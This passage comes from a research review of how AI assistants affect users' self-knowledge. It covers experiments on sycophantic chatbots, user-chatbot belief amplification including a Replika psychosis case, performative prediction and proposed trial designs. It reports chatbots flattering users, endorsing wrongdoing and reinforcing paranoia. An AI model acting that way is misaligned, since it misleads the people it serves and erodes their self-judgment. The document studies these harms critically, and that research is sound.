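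The experiment also had only one short session, and participants completed the second questionnaire right after it. The researchers describe the changes as short-term, and Brotzeller cites theories that a self-concept changes permanently only after many consistent experiences. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and people may perceive newer ones differently. The study gives good evidence that people rated themselves slightly differently after a personal conversation, but much weaker evidence that they took on the chatbot's traits.

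### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate. It comes partly from training, in which people score a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher scores. People like to hear that they are right, so agreeable answers tend to score well.

If a chatbot agrees that Nice is the capital of France, a user can look it up, but she can't look up whether she was unfair to a colleague. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image. A chatbot can do this while contradicting what a user says. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers that she did what was right for her, it disagrees with her statement but affirms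 her action.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models still endorsed the poster's behavior 51% of the time.

The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized their actions. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who got support felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or change their behavior, by half a point in the real conflicts. When people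 wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

People who thought the imagined reply came from a human were affected just as much as those who thought it came from an AI, even though they trusted the human more. A warm, human-like tone made no difference either. Participants often described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair, and the more objective they thought their adviser was, the more its support influenced them.

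These experiments compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one. They had no neutral chatbot because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore don't show how much the support raised people's opinion of their own conduct and how much the criticism lowered it. It is also unclear which group judged themselves more accurately in the real conflicts, where some participants may have been right. Those conflicts had no outside verdict like the one Reddit users had given on the imagined conflicts.

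### Confidence and self-ratings

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) studied people's opinion of themselves more directly. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views and more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

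Other results suggest that disagreement lowers confidence more reliably than agreement raises it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with an ordinary chatbot, one of two sycophantic versions or an "objective" version. Their confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. But the odds of becoming less confident were about five times higher with the objective chatbot than with the ordinary one. Participants also rated the objective chatbot as less respectful and were less satisfied with it.

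The longest experiment found little sign that sycophancy inflates people's view of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies by researchers at Oxford and Stanford, with 3,075 participants. In one, the researchers asked 1,364 Americans to have either no conversations with GPT-4o or 12 over three weeks, about personal matters such as neglecting their sleep or ending a friendship. Among those who talked to it, GPT-4o was set to agree with some, stay neutral with others and challenge the rest.

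After three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, people didn't rate themselves significantly more favorably against the average person than people with a neutral chatbot did (d = 0.06), and they were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). They rated themselves slightly higher relative to people they knew (d = 0.11), but this could be chance. They felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging chatbot did, but not more than people with the neutral one.

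Different comparisons may explain much of the conflict between these studies. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues used a critical chatbot as their comparison, which may account for much of the large effects they found. But the studies also measured different outcomes, since how much people blame someone else is not the same as how right they feel. And people whom a neutral chatbot doesn't correct may already think too well of their own behavior.

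Small average effects could also hide large ones in a few people. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that people who get used to constant praise may become overconfident and worse at correcting themselves, but offers no data on this. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), only about 0.26% of the users studied worried that chatbots inflate or distort people's view of themselves. Such worries are a poor measure of how often this happens, though, because someone with an inflated self-image is unlikely to notice it.

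Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, at least partly. The model's age matters less here than in Li and colleagues' study, because the researchers deliberately made the chatbots agreeable or critical. The results show how agreement affects people, but not how often current models agree when they shouldn't.

### How a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other

These experiments mostly treat influence as running from the chatbot to the user. Dohnány and colleagues argue that it runs both ways, in a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that she has never been able to stand up for herself. It replies that this must be exhausting and asks when it began. Ruth then thinks of three examples and describes them with more conviction. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so as the conversation increasingly portrays Ruth as a pushover,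 its replies fit that picture more closely. Neither Ruth nor the chatbot has mentioned the times she did stand up for herself.

The loop can therefore strengthen an unflattering belief as easily as a flattering one. A sycophantic assistant could agree with Ruth's harsh view of herself or insist that she is wonderful. Swann's theory suggests that she might find the agreement more convincing.

A calculation shows why such confirmation is misleading. Imagine that Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a good manager, and asks an adviser. An honest and reasonably perceptive adviser would say yes 80% of the time if she is and 20% of the time if she isn't, so a yes multiplies the odds by 4. A sycophantic chatbot says yes 95% of the time in either case, so its yes should leave her odds unchanged:

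Honest adviser: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

Sycophantic chatbot: 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

If Ruth mistakes the chatbot for an honest adviser and asks it three times, she will multiply her odds by 4 each time, or by 64 in total. She will end up 98% sure that she is a good manager, even though the answers gave her no evidence of it.

Ruth could avoid this if she knew how often the chatbot would have said yes anyway, but users rarely know that. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs with a sycophantic chatbot, so in theory this can happen to people who are neither gullible nor ill.

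Much of the evidence for real spirals comes from individual cases. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis. Dohnány and colleagues write that two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients at British mental health clinics. Such cases can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusion, made it worse or merely agreed with it.

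Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a chatbot and its user can increase each other's paranoia. They ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. They instructed the simulated users to be more or less paranoid about an incident at work, and the chatbot to respond in one of six ways, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Over ten turns, paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. This is evidence that a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user, but the researchers acknowledge that little can be learned from simulated users about how people think.

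Experiments with people support parts of the account. Rathje and colleagues found that people became more certain when a chatbot agreed with them, and Glickman and Sharot found that people judging faces picked up an AI's bias. Particle News' *New studies find sycophantic chatbots boost user certainty as disempowerment cases rise* reports on an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which estimated that roughly 1 in 1,300 distorted the user's view of reality. That estimate covers all sorts of beliefs, not just those about oneself.

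No experiment described here has followed the whole loop in real users. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study came closest. Its participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but their certainty did not grow from session to session. However, the researchers wiped the chat history after each conversation, which would have interrupted any loop that depends on the chatbot remembering what the user said. An assistant that remembers past conversations could behave differently.

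### Who shapes a person's life story

Osler looks beyond self-ratings to the story people tell about their lives. If someone describes an awkward conversation at work and a chatbot replies that they were brave, they may not have thought of it that way before, and "brave" may become part of how they remember the day. Osler uses the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term "narrative deference" for cases in which someone else gains authority over how a person tells an experience central to their life. A chatbot has learned from texts full of stereotypes, though it may seem impartial, and Osler worries that it will nudge people from marginalized groups toward conventional stories about themselves.

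Osler also has the opposite worry, that users have too much control. They choose what to tell the chatbot and can keep prompting it until it supports the story they prefer. It then seems that someone else has confirmed their story, when they have only confirmed it themselves. The two worries are compatible, since Ruth might steer her assistant toward the view that she is a victim of her employer and then accept that view because the assistant seems objective.

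One reply is that nobody writes their life story alone. Friends and relatives supply interpretations too, sometimes cruel or self-serving ones. A therapist may suggest that a client's trouble at work goes back to childhood, and the client may believe it for decades. People can also fill a diary with excuses that nobody challenges. On this view, chatbots are just one more influence on how people see themselves, and they respond more patiently than most people do.

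This reply is right that outside influence alone isn't the problem, so the case against chatbots has to depend on how they differ from other influences. Some of these differences are doubtful. Chatbots may be no more flattering than friends, since Cheng and colleagues compared them with strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship to protect. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people said they wanted validation more from those close to them than from an AI (d = 0.64). It is also unclear whether people defer to chatbots because they are machines, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were influenced equally by replies they attributed to a human.

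Other differences are more convincing. A friend who was at the dinner can say that Ruth wasn't as rude as she remembers, while a chatbot usually has only her account. An assistant that can read her messages has more to go on, but it didn't hear the conversation either. A therapist also relies largely on what clients say, but is trained to question it and can lose their license for serious misconduct.

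Users have far more control over a chatbot than over a person. They can tell it to be more supportive or start a new chat, whereas a friend or relative will remember last week's argument. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them. People have even more control over what they write in a diary, but they are less likely to mistake it for a second opinion.

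That mistake is easier to make with a chatbot. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. The chatbots' personal, positive language seemed to build trust and make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

Chatbots also differ from therapists in scale. A bad therapist can mislead a few hundred clients, but millions of people use a single model, which may give many of them the same interpretation. It is unknown whether this is already making people's views of themselves more alike, given the weaknesses in Li and colleagues' evidence.

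Chatbots may also affect how much people rely on others to correct them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' research, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about their problem enough than people who used a neutral one (d = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the problem (d = 0.18). If Ruth therefore doesn't call her sister, she won't hear from the person most likely to tell her that she has always been bossy. In the three-week study, however, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, although they found that time slightly less satisfying.

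## How to test whether an assistant damages self-knowledge

A company can't rely on users to report whether its assistant has misled them about themselves, because a user it has convinced of something false will think they have learned something. Most experiments on feedback don't answer the question either, because they measured how people felt, performed or rated themselves. Only a few checked whether people were right about themselves.

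### Four losses and how to measure them

Epistemic harm, or damage to a person as a knower, is too broad to test directly, so researchers could look for four losses in people who use an assistant that describes them.

| Loss | How it might show in Ruth | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate beliefs about oneself | She thinks she stays up late most nights, but does so once a week | Her predictions about herself, compared with what she later does |
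| Worse calibration | She becomes surer of her self-judgments without being right more often | Her confidence in each prediction, scored against the outcome |
| Less ability to judge oneself without the system | She can't say how she slept until she has seen her score | The same judgments, weeks after she stops using the assistant |
| A narrower range of self-descriptions | She used to call herself restless, funny and impatient, and now just says "anxious" | Descriptions in her own words, before and after |

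Later behavior is a good standard for accuracy because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Ruth. She can predict how many nights next month she will go to bed after midnight, and researchers can count them. Predicting may change what she does, but usually only slightly. The assistant's remarks may change her behavior more, so some questions should be about habits the assistant has never mentioned. Feelings are harder to check because researchers can't count them. The nearest substitute is to ask Ruth how she feels at random moments and compare her answers with what she believes about her feelings in general.

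Calibration requires her to state how sure she is. Suppose Ruth makes ten predictions about the coming week, says she is 90% sure of each, and gets six right. Her confidence exceeds her success rate by 30 percentage points. The Brier score, a common way to grade such predictions, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction comes true, 0 if it doesn't), squares it and averages the results:

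(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

Lower Brier scores are better. Ruth would have scored 0.24 if she had said 60% each time, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Her overconfidence therefore makes her score worse than if she had answered 50% every time. Researchers should report the 30-point gap as well as the Brier score, because the score also improves when people know more.

To detect a loss of ability, a study has to take the assistant away. *Althea* (2026) uses this approach for fact-checking. It examines whether people make lasting gains in checking claims when an AI helps them weigh the evidence but leaves the verdict to them. A similar study of self-knowledge would withdraw the assistant for a month, then compare its former users' self-knowledge with that of people who never had it.

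Losing a skill isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Judging oneself seems to be such a skill, because without it Ruth couldn't notice when her assistant was wrong.

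Narrowing is the least studied of the four. In the theoretical paper *Mental AI*, Kim (2026) calls it "expressive compression" and predicts that people who keep hearing a few machine-friendly labels will describe themselves in less varied ways. Kim cites indirect evidence. In one experiment, AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. In another, job applicants gave shorter answers when they expected a computer to evaluate them. To test the prediction, researchers could have raters count the distinct traits in each participant's self-description without knowing who had used the assistant. The count means little unless researchers also check accuracy, because a description with fewer traits isn't necessarily worse. Ruth, for example, might drop the word "lazy" after learning that she was short of sleep.

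User satisfaction doesn't measure whether an assistant damages self-knowledge. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often conversations with Claude distort people's view of reality, and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Asking whether a description "felt accurate" is no better. A description that repeats Ruth's mistakes about herself will feel accurate to her, and so will a false one that she has already adopted. The question also doesn't measure how confident she should be, what she could work out alone, or which parts of herself she has stopped mentioning.

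### Predictions that change what they predict

A system's accuracy is harder to measure once people have seen its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Ruth might hear that she is likely to be anxious on Sunday, arrange to see a friend and have a pleasant evening.

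In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the lowest risk, which means the lowest average error:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for one person's data and actual outcome, and ℓ for the size of the model's error on that person. E means the average, and D is the population the people come from. The formula assumes that D stays the same whichever model the developers choose.

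If predictions influence people, each model produces its own population, D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues call the average error on that population the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

There are now two ways for a model to be the best. A stable model, θₛ, has the lowest error on the population that it has itself produced:

θₛ minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

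An optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest error when each model faces the population it would produce:

θₒ minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Suppose, as an invented example, that without any predictions, users who send short messages on Sunday evenings are anxious 60% of the time and other users 40% of the time. An assistant then tells each user how likely they are to be anxious. Hearing this prediction raises the user's real chance of anxiety by one percentage point for every three points the prediction is above 50%, and lowers it by one point for every three points the prediction is below 50%.

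| Model | What it tells users with short messages | How many are then anxious | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 60% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |
| Stable | 65% | 65% | 0.2275 |
| Optimal | 80% | 70% | 0.2200 |

The model trained on old data soon looks out of date, because 63.3% of these users are now anxious. If the developers retrain it to report 63.3%, the real figure rises to 64.4%. With further retraining, both figures settle at 65%. The optimal model, meaning only the one with the lowest prediction error, exaggerates the figure and has the lowest error because its exaggeration makes people more predictable. It also leaves ten percentage points more of these users anxious than if the assistant had given no feedback. A company that rewarded accuracy alone could therefore end up rewarding a model that makes more users anxious.

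The figures come from formulas that Perdomo and colleagues derived for a biased coin. If μ is the original distance from 50% and ε is the strength of the influence, the stable model's distance from 50% is μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal model's is μ / (1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 1/3, the two distances are 0.15 and 0.30.

A stable model can appear accurate and still be useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can match outcomes almost perfectly while explaining none of the differences between people. In Perdomo's example, the real chance of an event always ends up one percentage point from the forecast. A model that forecasts roughly 50% for everyone is then almost exactly right about how often the event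 happens, but its forecasts don't help predict when. If the model forecast 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time, so the model would be wrong only 1% of the time.

An accurate prediction model can still do serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they no longer get the treatment, although their tumors respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model separates long from short survival better than before. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy after its release would think it was a success.

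### Why later agreement is weak evidence

Kim applies the same reasoning to mental states. Suppose an assistant infers that Ruth is anxious and tells her so, and a month later she reports anxiety. The assistant may have detected real anxiety. It may also have made her anxious, taught her to call her unease anxiety, or changed what she says and does without changing how she feels. If the label reached her employer or doctor, they may have begun to treat her differently. Each of these would make her later report more likely to match the assistant's inference.

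Kim calls this problem "post-deployment criterion endogeneity". The criterion is whatever researchers check the inference against, and it is endogenous when the inference helped produce it. If the assistant's inference helped produce Ruth's report of anxiety, her report is no longer independent evidence that the assistant was right.

Performative prediction covers part of this, but Kim argues that self-reports add a difficulty. A high interest rate can cause a borrower to default, but whether the borrower has defaulted doesn't depend on how they see themselves. When Ruth reports anxiety, she both gives evidence about her state and interprets it, perhaps with a word she got from the assistant.

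Suppose a system labels 300 users anxious and only 150 of them are. If the users describe their feelings correctly, the labels agree with 50% of their reports. The system then shows everyone their label. A month later, the 150 anxious users still report anxiety, and so do 60 of the other 150:

(150 + 60) / 300 = 70%

Agreement has risen from 50% to 70%, although the system's inferences are no more accurate than before. To find out why, researchers need a second group that is labeled in the same way but never sees the labels.

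| | Users who saw the label | Users who never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled anxious | 300 | 300 |
| Reported anxiety before | 150 | 150 |
| Reported anxiety a month later | 210 | 150 |
| Agreement a month later | 70% | 50% |

If users were randomly assigned to see their label or not, the difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of showing it. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. If agreement had also risen to 70% among users who never saw the label, the likely cause would be something that affected everyone, such as a stressful month.

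The comparison doesn't show whether the 60 people became anxious or only started to use the word. In this example we know they weren't anxious to begin with, but in a real study some might have been anxious without realizing it, in which case the label would have taught them something true. Researchers would need evidence other than self-reports to tell these cases apart.

Helping someone can also make a correct prediction about them look wrong. In the essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim imagines a system that correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from other people, then uses that prediction to help them stay in touch. In the earlier example, if the system had helped 60 of its 150 anxious users feel calm and nobody else had changed, agreement would have fallen to 30%.

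Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when a system always draws the same conclusion from the same records, there is nobody to compare with. If a company's system tells everyone with short Sunday messages that they seem anxious, the company generally can't separate the effect of hearing this from whatever else goes with short messages, even if it collects more of the same data. It can solve this by adding some randomness to the predictions and recording what it told each person. They also show that the effect can sometimes be estimated without randomness, but only under further assumptions.

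Kim's paper contains no new data, and nobody has yet measured how much disclosure inflates agreement for an AI assistant. According to Kim, the paper's central claim fails if reports from people who know their label lead to the same conclusions about accuracy as independent evidence does.

### A trial with five groups

A trial could separate the effects of measuring people, drawing conclusions about them and telling them those conclusions. For example, researchers could randomly assign adult volunteers to five groups in an eight-week study of an assistant.

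| Group | What happens for eight weeks | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | Nothing until the final tests | Shows how people do without the assistant |
| Measurement only | The assistant collects data and asks short questions | Differs from the first group if measurement affects people |
| Undisclosed inference | It also draws conclusions, but doesn't show or use them | Shows how accurate the conclusions are when nobody hears them |
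| True feedback | It shows people its conclusions once a week | Differs from undisclosed inference if telling people affects them |
| Mild sham feedback | It shows people conclusions about someone else | Differs from true feedback if the real content matters |

The assistant should use the same procedure to draw conclusions about people in the last three groups, and the researchers should store every conclusion. The measurement-only and undisclosed-inference groups should have similar outcomes, because a conclusion can't affect someone who never learns of it unless the assistant acts on it. A difference between these two groups would suggest that the conclusions are changing how the assistant behaves, perhaps by making its tone gentler with people it has classified as anxious.

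For the sham feedback, each participant could receive the remarks the assistant wrote about another participant, chosen at random. The wording and the mix of good and bad news would then match the true feedback. Some of these remarks would be correct by chance, so researchers couldn't treat them all as false. They should also remove anything alarming, such as a suggestion of depression. A remark like "You seem a little tense on Sunday evenings" is mild enough to keep.

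After eight weeks, the assistant stops. Everyone predicts their own behavior for the next two weeks, says how sure they are of each prediction, and writes a description of themselves. The researchers then count what people did. They repeat the tests one and six months later, because someone who has just spent eight weeks with an assistant may repeat its phrases without believing them. Kim recommends delayed tests and private reports for this reason. The later tests also show whether people can still judge themselves without help.

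As a further check, interviewers could rate each participant's anxiety, and friends could report on the participant's habits, without knowing the participant's group or the assistant's conclusion. A doctor who has read the assistant's label can't judge it independently. It is harder to keep the label from friends, because participants may tell them. Friends are also relatively poor judges of anxiety, so their reports would be more useful for visible habits such as lateness.

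The researchers should also count how many people end up badly overconfident, since an average can hide them. Before the trial, they might set a limit, such as confidence that exceeds a person's success rate by 20 points or more in the final tests. Some people will be over the limit whatever the assistant does, so the researchers should compare the count between groups. If 18% of people who receive true feedback are over the limit, compared with 10% of people who aren't told what the assistant inferred about them, the feedback pushed at least 8 in every 100 people over it. The number could be higher if the feedback also kept some people under the limit who would otherwise have been over it. The trial can't show which individuals the feedback harmed, because nobody can be in both groups.

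### When the first questionnaire changes the result

The trial described so far has no questionnaire at the start. Adding one would show how each person changed, but it might also make people more receptive to the feedback. Someone who has just answered twenty questions about anxiety may take more notice when an assistant calls them anxious.

The Solomon four-group design tests for this. As Miles and colleagues describe it, researchers randomly assign people to receive the treatment or not, and also to complete a first assessment or not. For example, if the treatment is true feedback, average anxiety at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, might be as follows.

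| | First questionnaire | No first questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback | 56 | 52 |
| No feedback | 51 | 50 |

The feedback raises anxiety by 5 points among people who filled in the first questionnaire but by only 2 points among those who didn't, so the questionnaire adds 3 points to the effect. If everyone in the trial had filled it in, the measured effect would have been 5 points. Most users of a real product never fill in a research questionnaire, so 2 points is the better estimate for them.

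With four equal groups, the design needs about four times as many people to detect that 3-point interaction as to detect a 3-point overall effect of feedback. Miles and colleagues cite a review that found only ten Solomon studies, and too few of them were good enough to show whether first assessments generally bias trials.

MERIT, the British project on how measurement affects trials, recommends this design only when several warning signs suggest a serious problem. A trial of an assistant like Ruth's has many of the signs French and colleagues list. Researchers would study anxiety and everyday behavior, rely partly on self-reports, measure people repeatedly and show some of them the results at once. Participants would also know whether they were getting feedback. Researchers could keep the cost down by adding the extra questionnaire only to the true-feedback and undisclosed-inference groups.

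French and colleagues make 14 recommendations, six of which concern identifying problems early. They advise researchers to consider how measurement might affect participants, both at the outset and at every later stage. Researchers should also check for warning signs and write down how measurement could cause a reaction. They should compare the amount of measurement with the amount of treatment, and consider what participants hope to gain from being measured. For example, someone might join this trial just to get a free report on their sleep, then drop out on learning that their group won't receive one.

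Two recommendations concern gathering more evidence. Researchers can run a small side study of measurement effects within the trial, and they should ask staff what participants say about the measurements. The other six are about the design itself:

- Measure as little as possible.
- Take data from existing records where you can.
- Measure every group in the same way.
- Avoid measurements that resemble the treatment.
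- Consider hiding what you are measuring, or the results.
- Plan the analysis of measurement effects in advance.

The five-group trial deliberately breaks the rule about measuring every group in the same way. Its no-measurement group helps researchers estimate the effect of measurement, but they shouldn't use it to judge the feedback, because people who get feedback are also measured. The rule that measurements shouldn't resemble the product is also hard to follow. Many assistants already ask a daily question about anxiety, so asking every group one would give the comparison groups part of the product. Phone records and a few tests at the end would interfere less.

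### Numbers, consent and scales that shift

A trial like this needs a lot of people. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind on chatbots that personalize their advice. To have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, with an allowance for testing many outcomes, they aimed for 380 people in each of three groups. Five groups of that size would need 1,900 people. The required number grows quickly as the effect gets smaller:

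people per group = 380 × (0.30 / d)²

Detecting an effect of 0.20 would take 855 people per group, or almost 4,300 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.06, the average for questions about health behavior, would take 9,500 per group. A realistic trial could therefore rule out large effects of measurement but not small ones. Counting harmed individuals would take fewer people. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the share harmed from 10% to 18%, researchers would need about 390 people per group if they tested nothing else.

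Sham feedback raises the hardest ethical question because the trial would deliberately risk damaging participants' self-knowledge. French and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes withhold information if the study would otherwise fail. They say the research must have strong scientific merit, an ethics committee must approve the plan, and researchers should withhold as little as possible for as short a time as possible. Volunteers can consent beforehand to receiving some feedback that may be wrong, but this might make all of them more skeptical than ordinary users.

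Delaying the debriefing to see whether false feedback has lasting effects would leave people misinformed for six months. It would be better to tell them the truth after the first tests and use the later ones to check whether they still believe the feedback. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who dropped out, told them which group they had been in and let them have their data deleted. A pilot can also reveal problems before the main study. In their two-day pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions.

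Researchers may be able to avoid sham feedback altogether. Any real system makes mistakes, so they can compare wrongly labeled people who saw their label with wrongly labeled people who didn't, as in the example of the 300 users. This works only if good independent evidence shows which labels are wrong. Withholding inferences can also cause harm. If the assistant finds signs that someone may be suicidal, the researchers need a plan for getting them help, even if that person then has to leave the undisclosed group.

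Miles and colleagues note that people who repeatedly answer questions about their quality of life may also change the standard they judge it by, which researchers call response shift. Suppose Ruth rates her Sunday anxiety at 6 out of 10. After eight weeks of reading about how severe anxiety can be, she rates the same feeling at 4 because her idea of a 10 has changed. The lower score makes her appear calmer than she is.

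Researchers can check whether participants' rating standards have changed by having everyone rate the same fictional person, such as a man who lies awake for an hour before a work trip, at the start and end of the trial. If Ruth's ratings of herself and of him both fall by two points, her standard has probably changed. Researchers can also ask her at the end to rate the first week again, though she may not remember it well. Her new standard may be better, so the shift isn't necessarily a loss of self-knowledge, but researchers who ignored it would mistake it for a change in how she feels.

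### What current evaluations measure

No evaluation described here has measured all four losses. The broadest, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tested ten leading models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults rather than real people. Another model judged whether each chatbot had shown a helpful behavior or avoided a harmful one, using 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. Across 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the helpful behavior in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the judging model's in 83.3% of cases.

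A benchmark with simulated users is quick enough to run on every new model and can reveal that a chatbot flatters people or does their thinking for them. But a simulated user has no real habits or feelings to be wrong about, so if the chatbot calls one a born leader, the benchmark can't show whether a real person would have believed it.

Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, but they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. Their estimate that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations could seriously distort someone's view of reality therefore doesn't show how many did. For privacy reasons, the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over time. They did find some signs of actual harm. For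 example, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Experiments can follow the same people over time, but most have not measured self-knowledge. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or used a profile based on a survey, and for others it did neither. The five research questions were about how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they relied on it, how much they told it, how willing they were to seek its advice and whether they regretted what they had shared. None was about whether people came to know themselves better. People's sense of closeness and of the chatbot's usefulness changed mainly because they kept using it, not because it was personalized. Without the impersonal chatbot for comparison,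 the researchers might have attributed these changes to personalization.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and asked them before and after whether they would take a personal problem to an AI or a human. A shift toward AI could be an early sign that people trust their own judgment less, but it could also mean the AI was helpful. *Althea* describes a similar gap in research on learning. An analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations found that the assistant taught something in two-thirds of them, but couldn't show whether users had understood it or had just let the AI think for them.

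AI-Wrapped, a website from the MIT Media Lab, gives feedback closer to what Ruth receives. Fang, Karny and colleagues (*AI-Wrapped*, 2026) invited American adults to upload their ChatGPT or Claude history for 2025. Participants could delete anything they didn't want to share, and software removed names and contact details. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote each person a report on their main topics, their good and bad habits with AI, how they talked to it and their "archetype". Eighty-two people contributed 48,495 conversations.

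The reports flagged 73.2% of participants for relying too much on AI to manage their feelings or their work, and 86.6% for some form of perfectionism. These figures are weak evidence of how common such problems are, because the researchers instructed the model to give every participant exactly three "red flags", even those with sensible habits. They also told it to be "witty, slightly ruthless, and deeply observant", which may favor striking remarks over cautious ones. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the format may encourage stylized interpretations.

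Participants called their reports "accurate" and said they felt "seen", but Fang and colleagues didn't check the reports against other evidence about each person, include a comparison group or follow up with participants later. Their method does, however, give independent researchers access, with users' consent, to a year of real conversations.

The site could test self-knowledge with a few additions. Participants could first predict how they will use AI over the next month, such as how often they will ask it about their feelings, and say how sure they are. A random half would get their report immediately, and the rest would get it a month later. Everyone would then predict the same things again, and a second upload at the end of the month would show whether reading the report had made people more accurate or only more confident.

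## Design choices and legal rules for assistants that interpret their users

Companies have to decide how an assistant will talk about its users long before anyone has finished an eight-week trial of it, but designers can draw on experiments on scores, labels and chatbots. They could change the original remark, "You seem anxious on Sunday evenings", in at least three ways.

### Rewriting the remark about Sunday evenings

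The assistant could give Ruth only the data: "On Sundays you fall asleep about forty minutes later than usual, and your messages after six are shorter. I don't know why." This makes no claim about her feelings, and she can check both facts. Thinking about those hours may also remind her of the calls to her sister. But the remark isn't neutral, because the assistant has picked two facts out of thousands, and Ruth may guess what they are supposed to mean.

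It could instead start by asking, "How do you usually feel on Sunday evenings?" After she answers, it shows her the same two facts and adds, "This could be nerves about Monday, something you do on Sundays, or chance. Does any of these fit?" Because she answers first, the assistant's view can't influence her answer. But if the real reason isn't among the explanations it lists, she may settle for the closest one.

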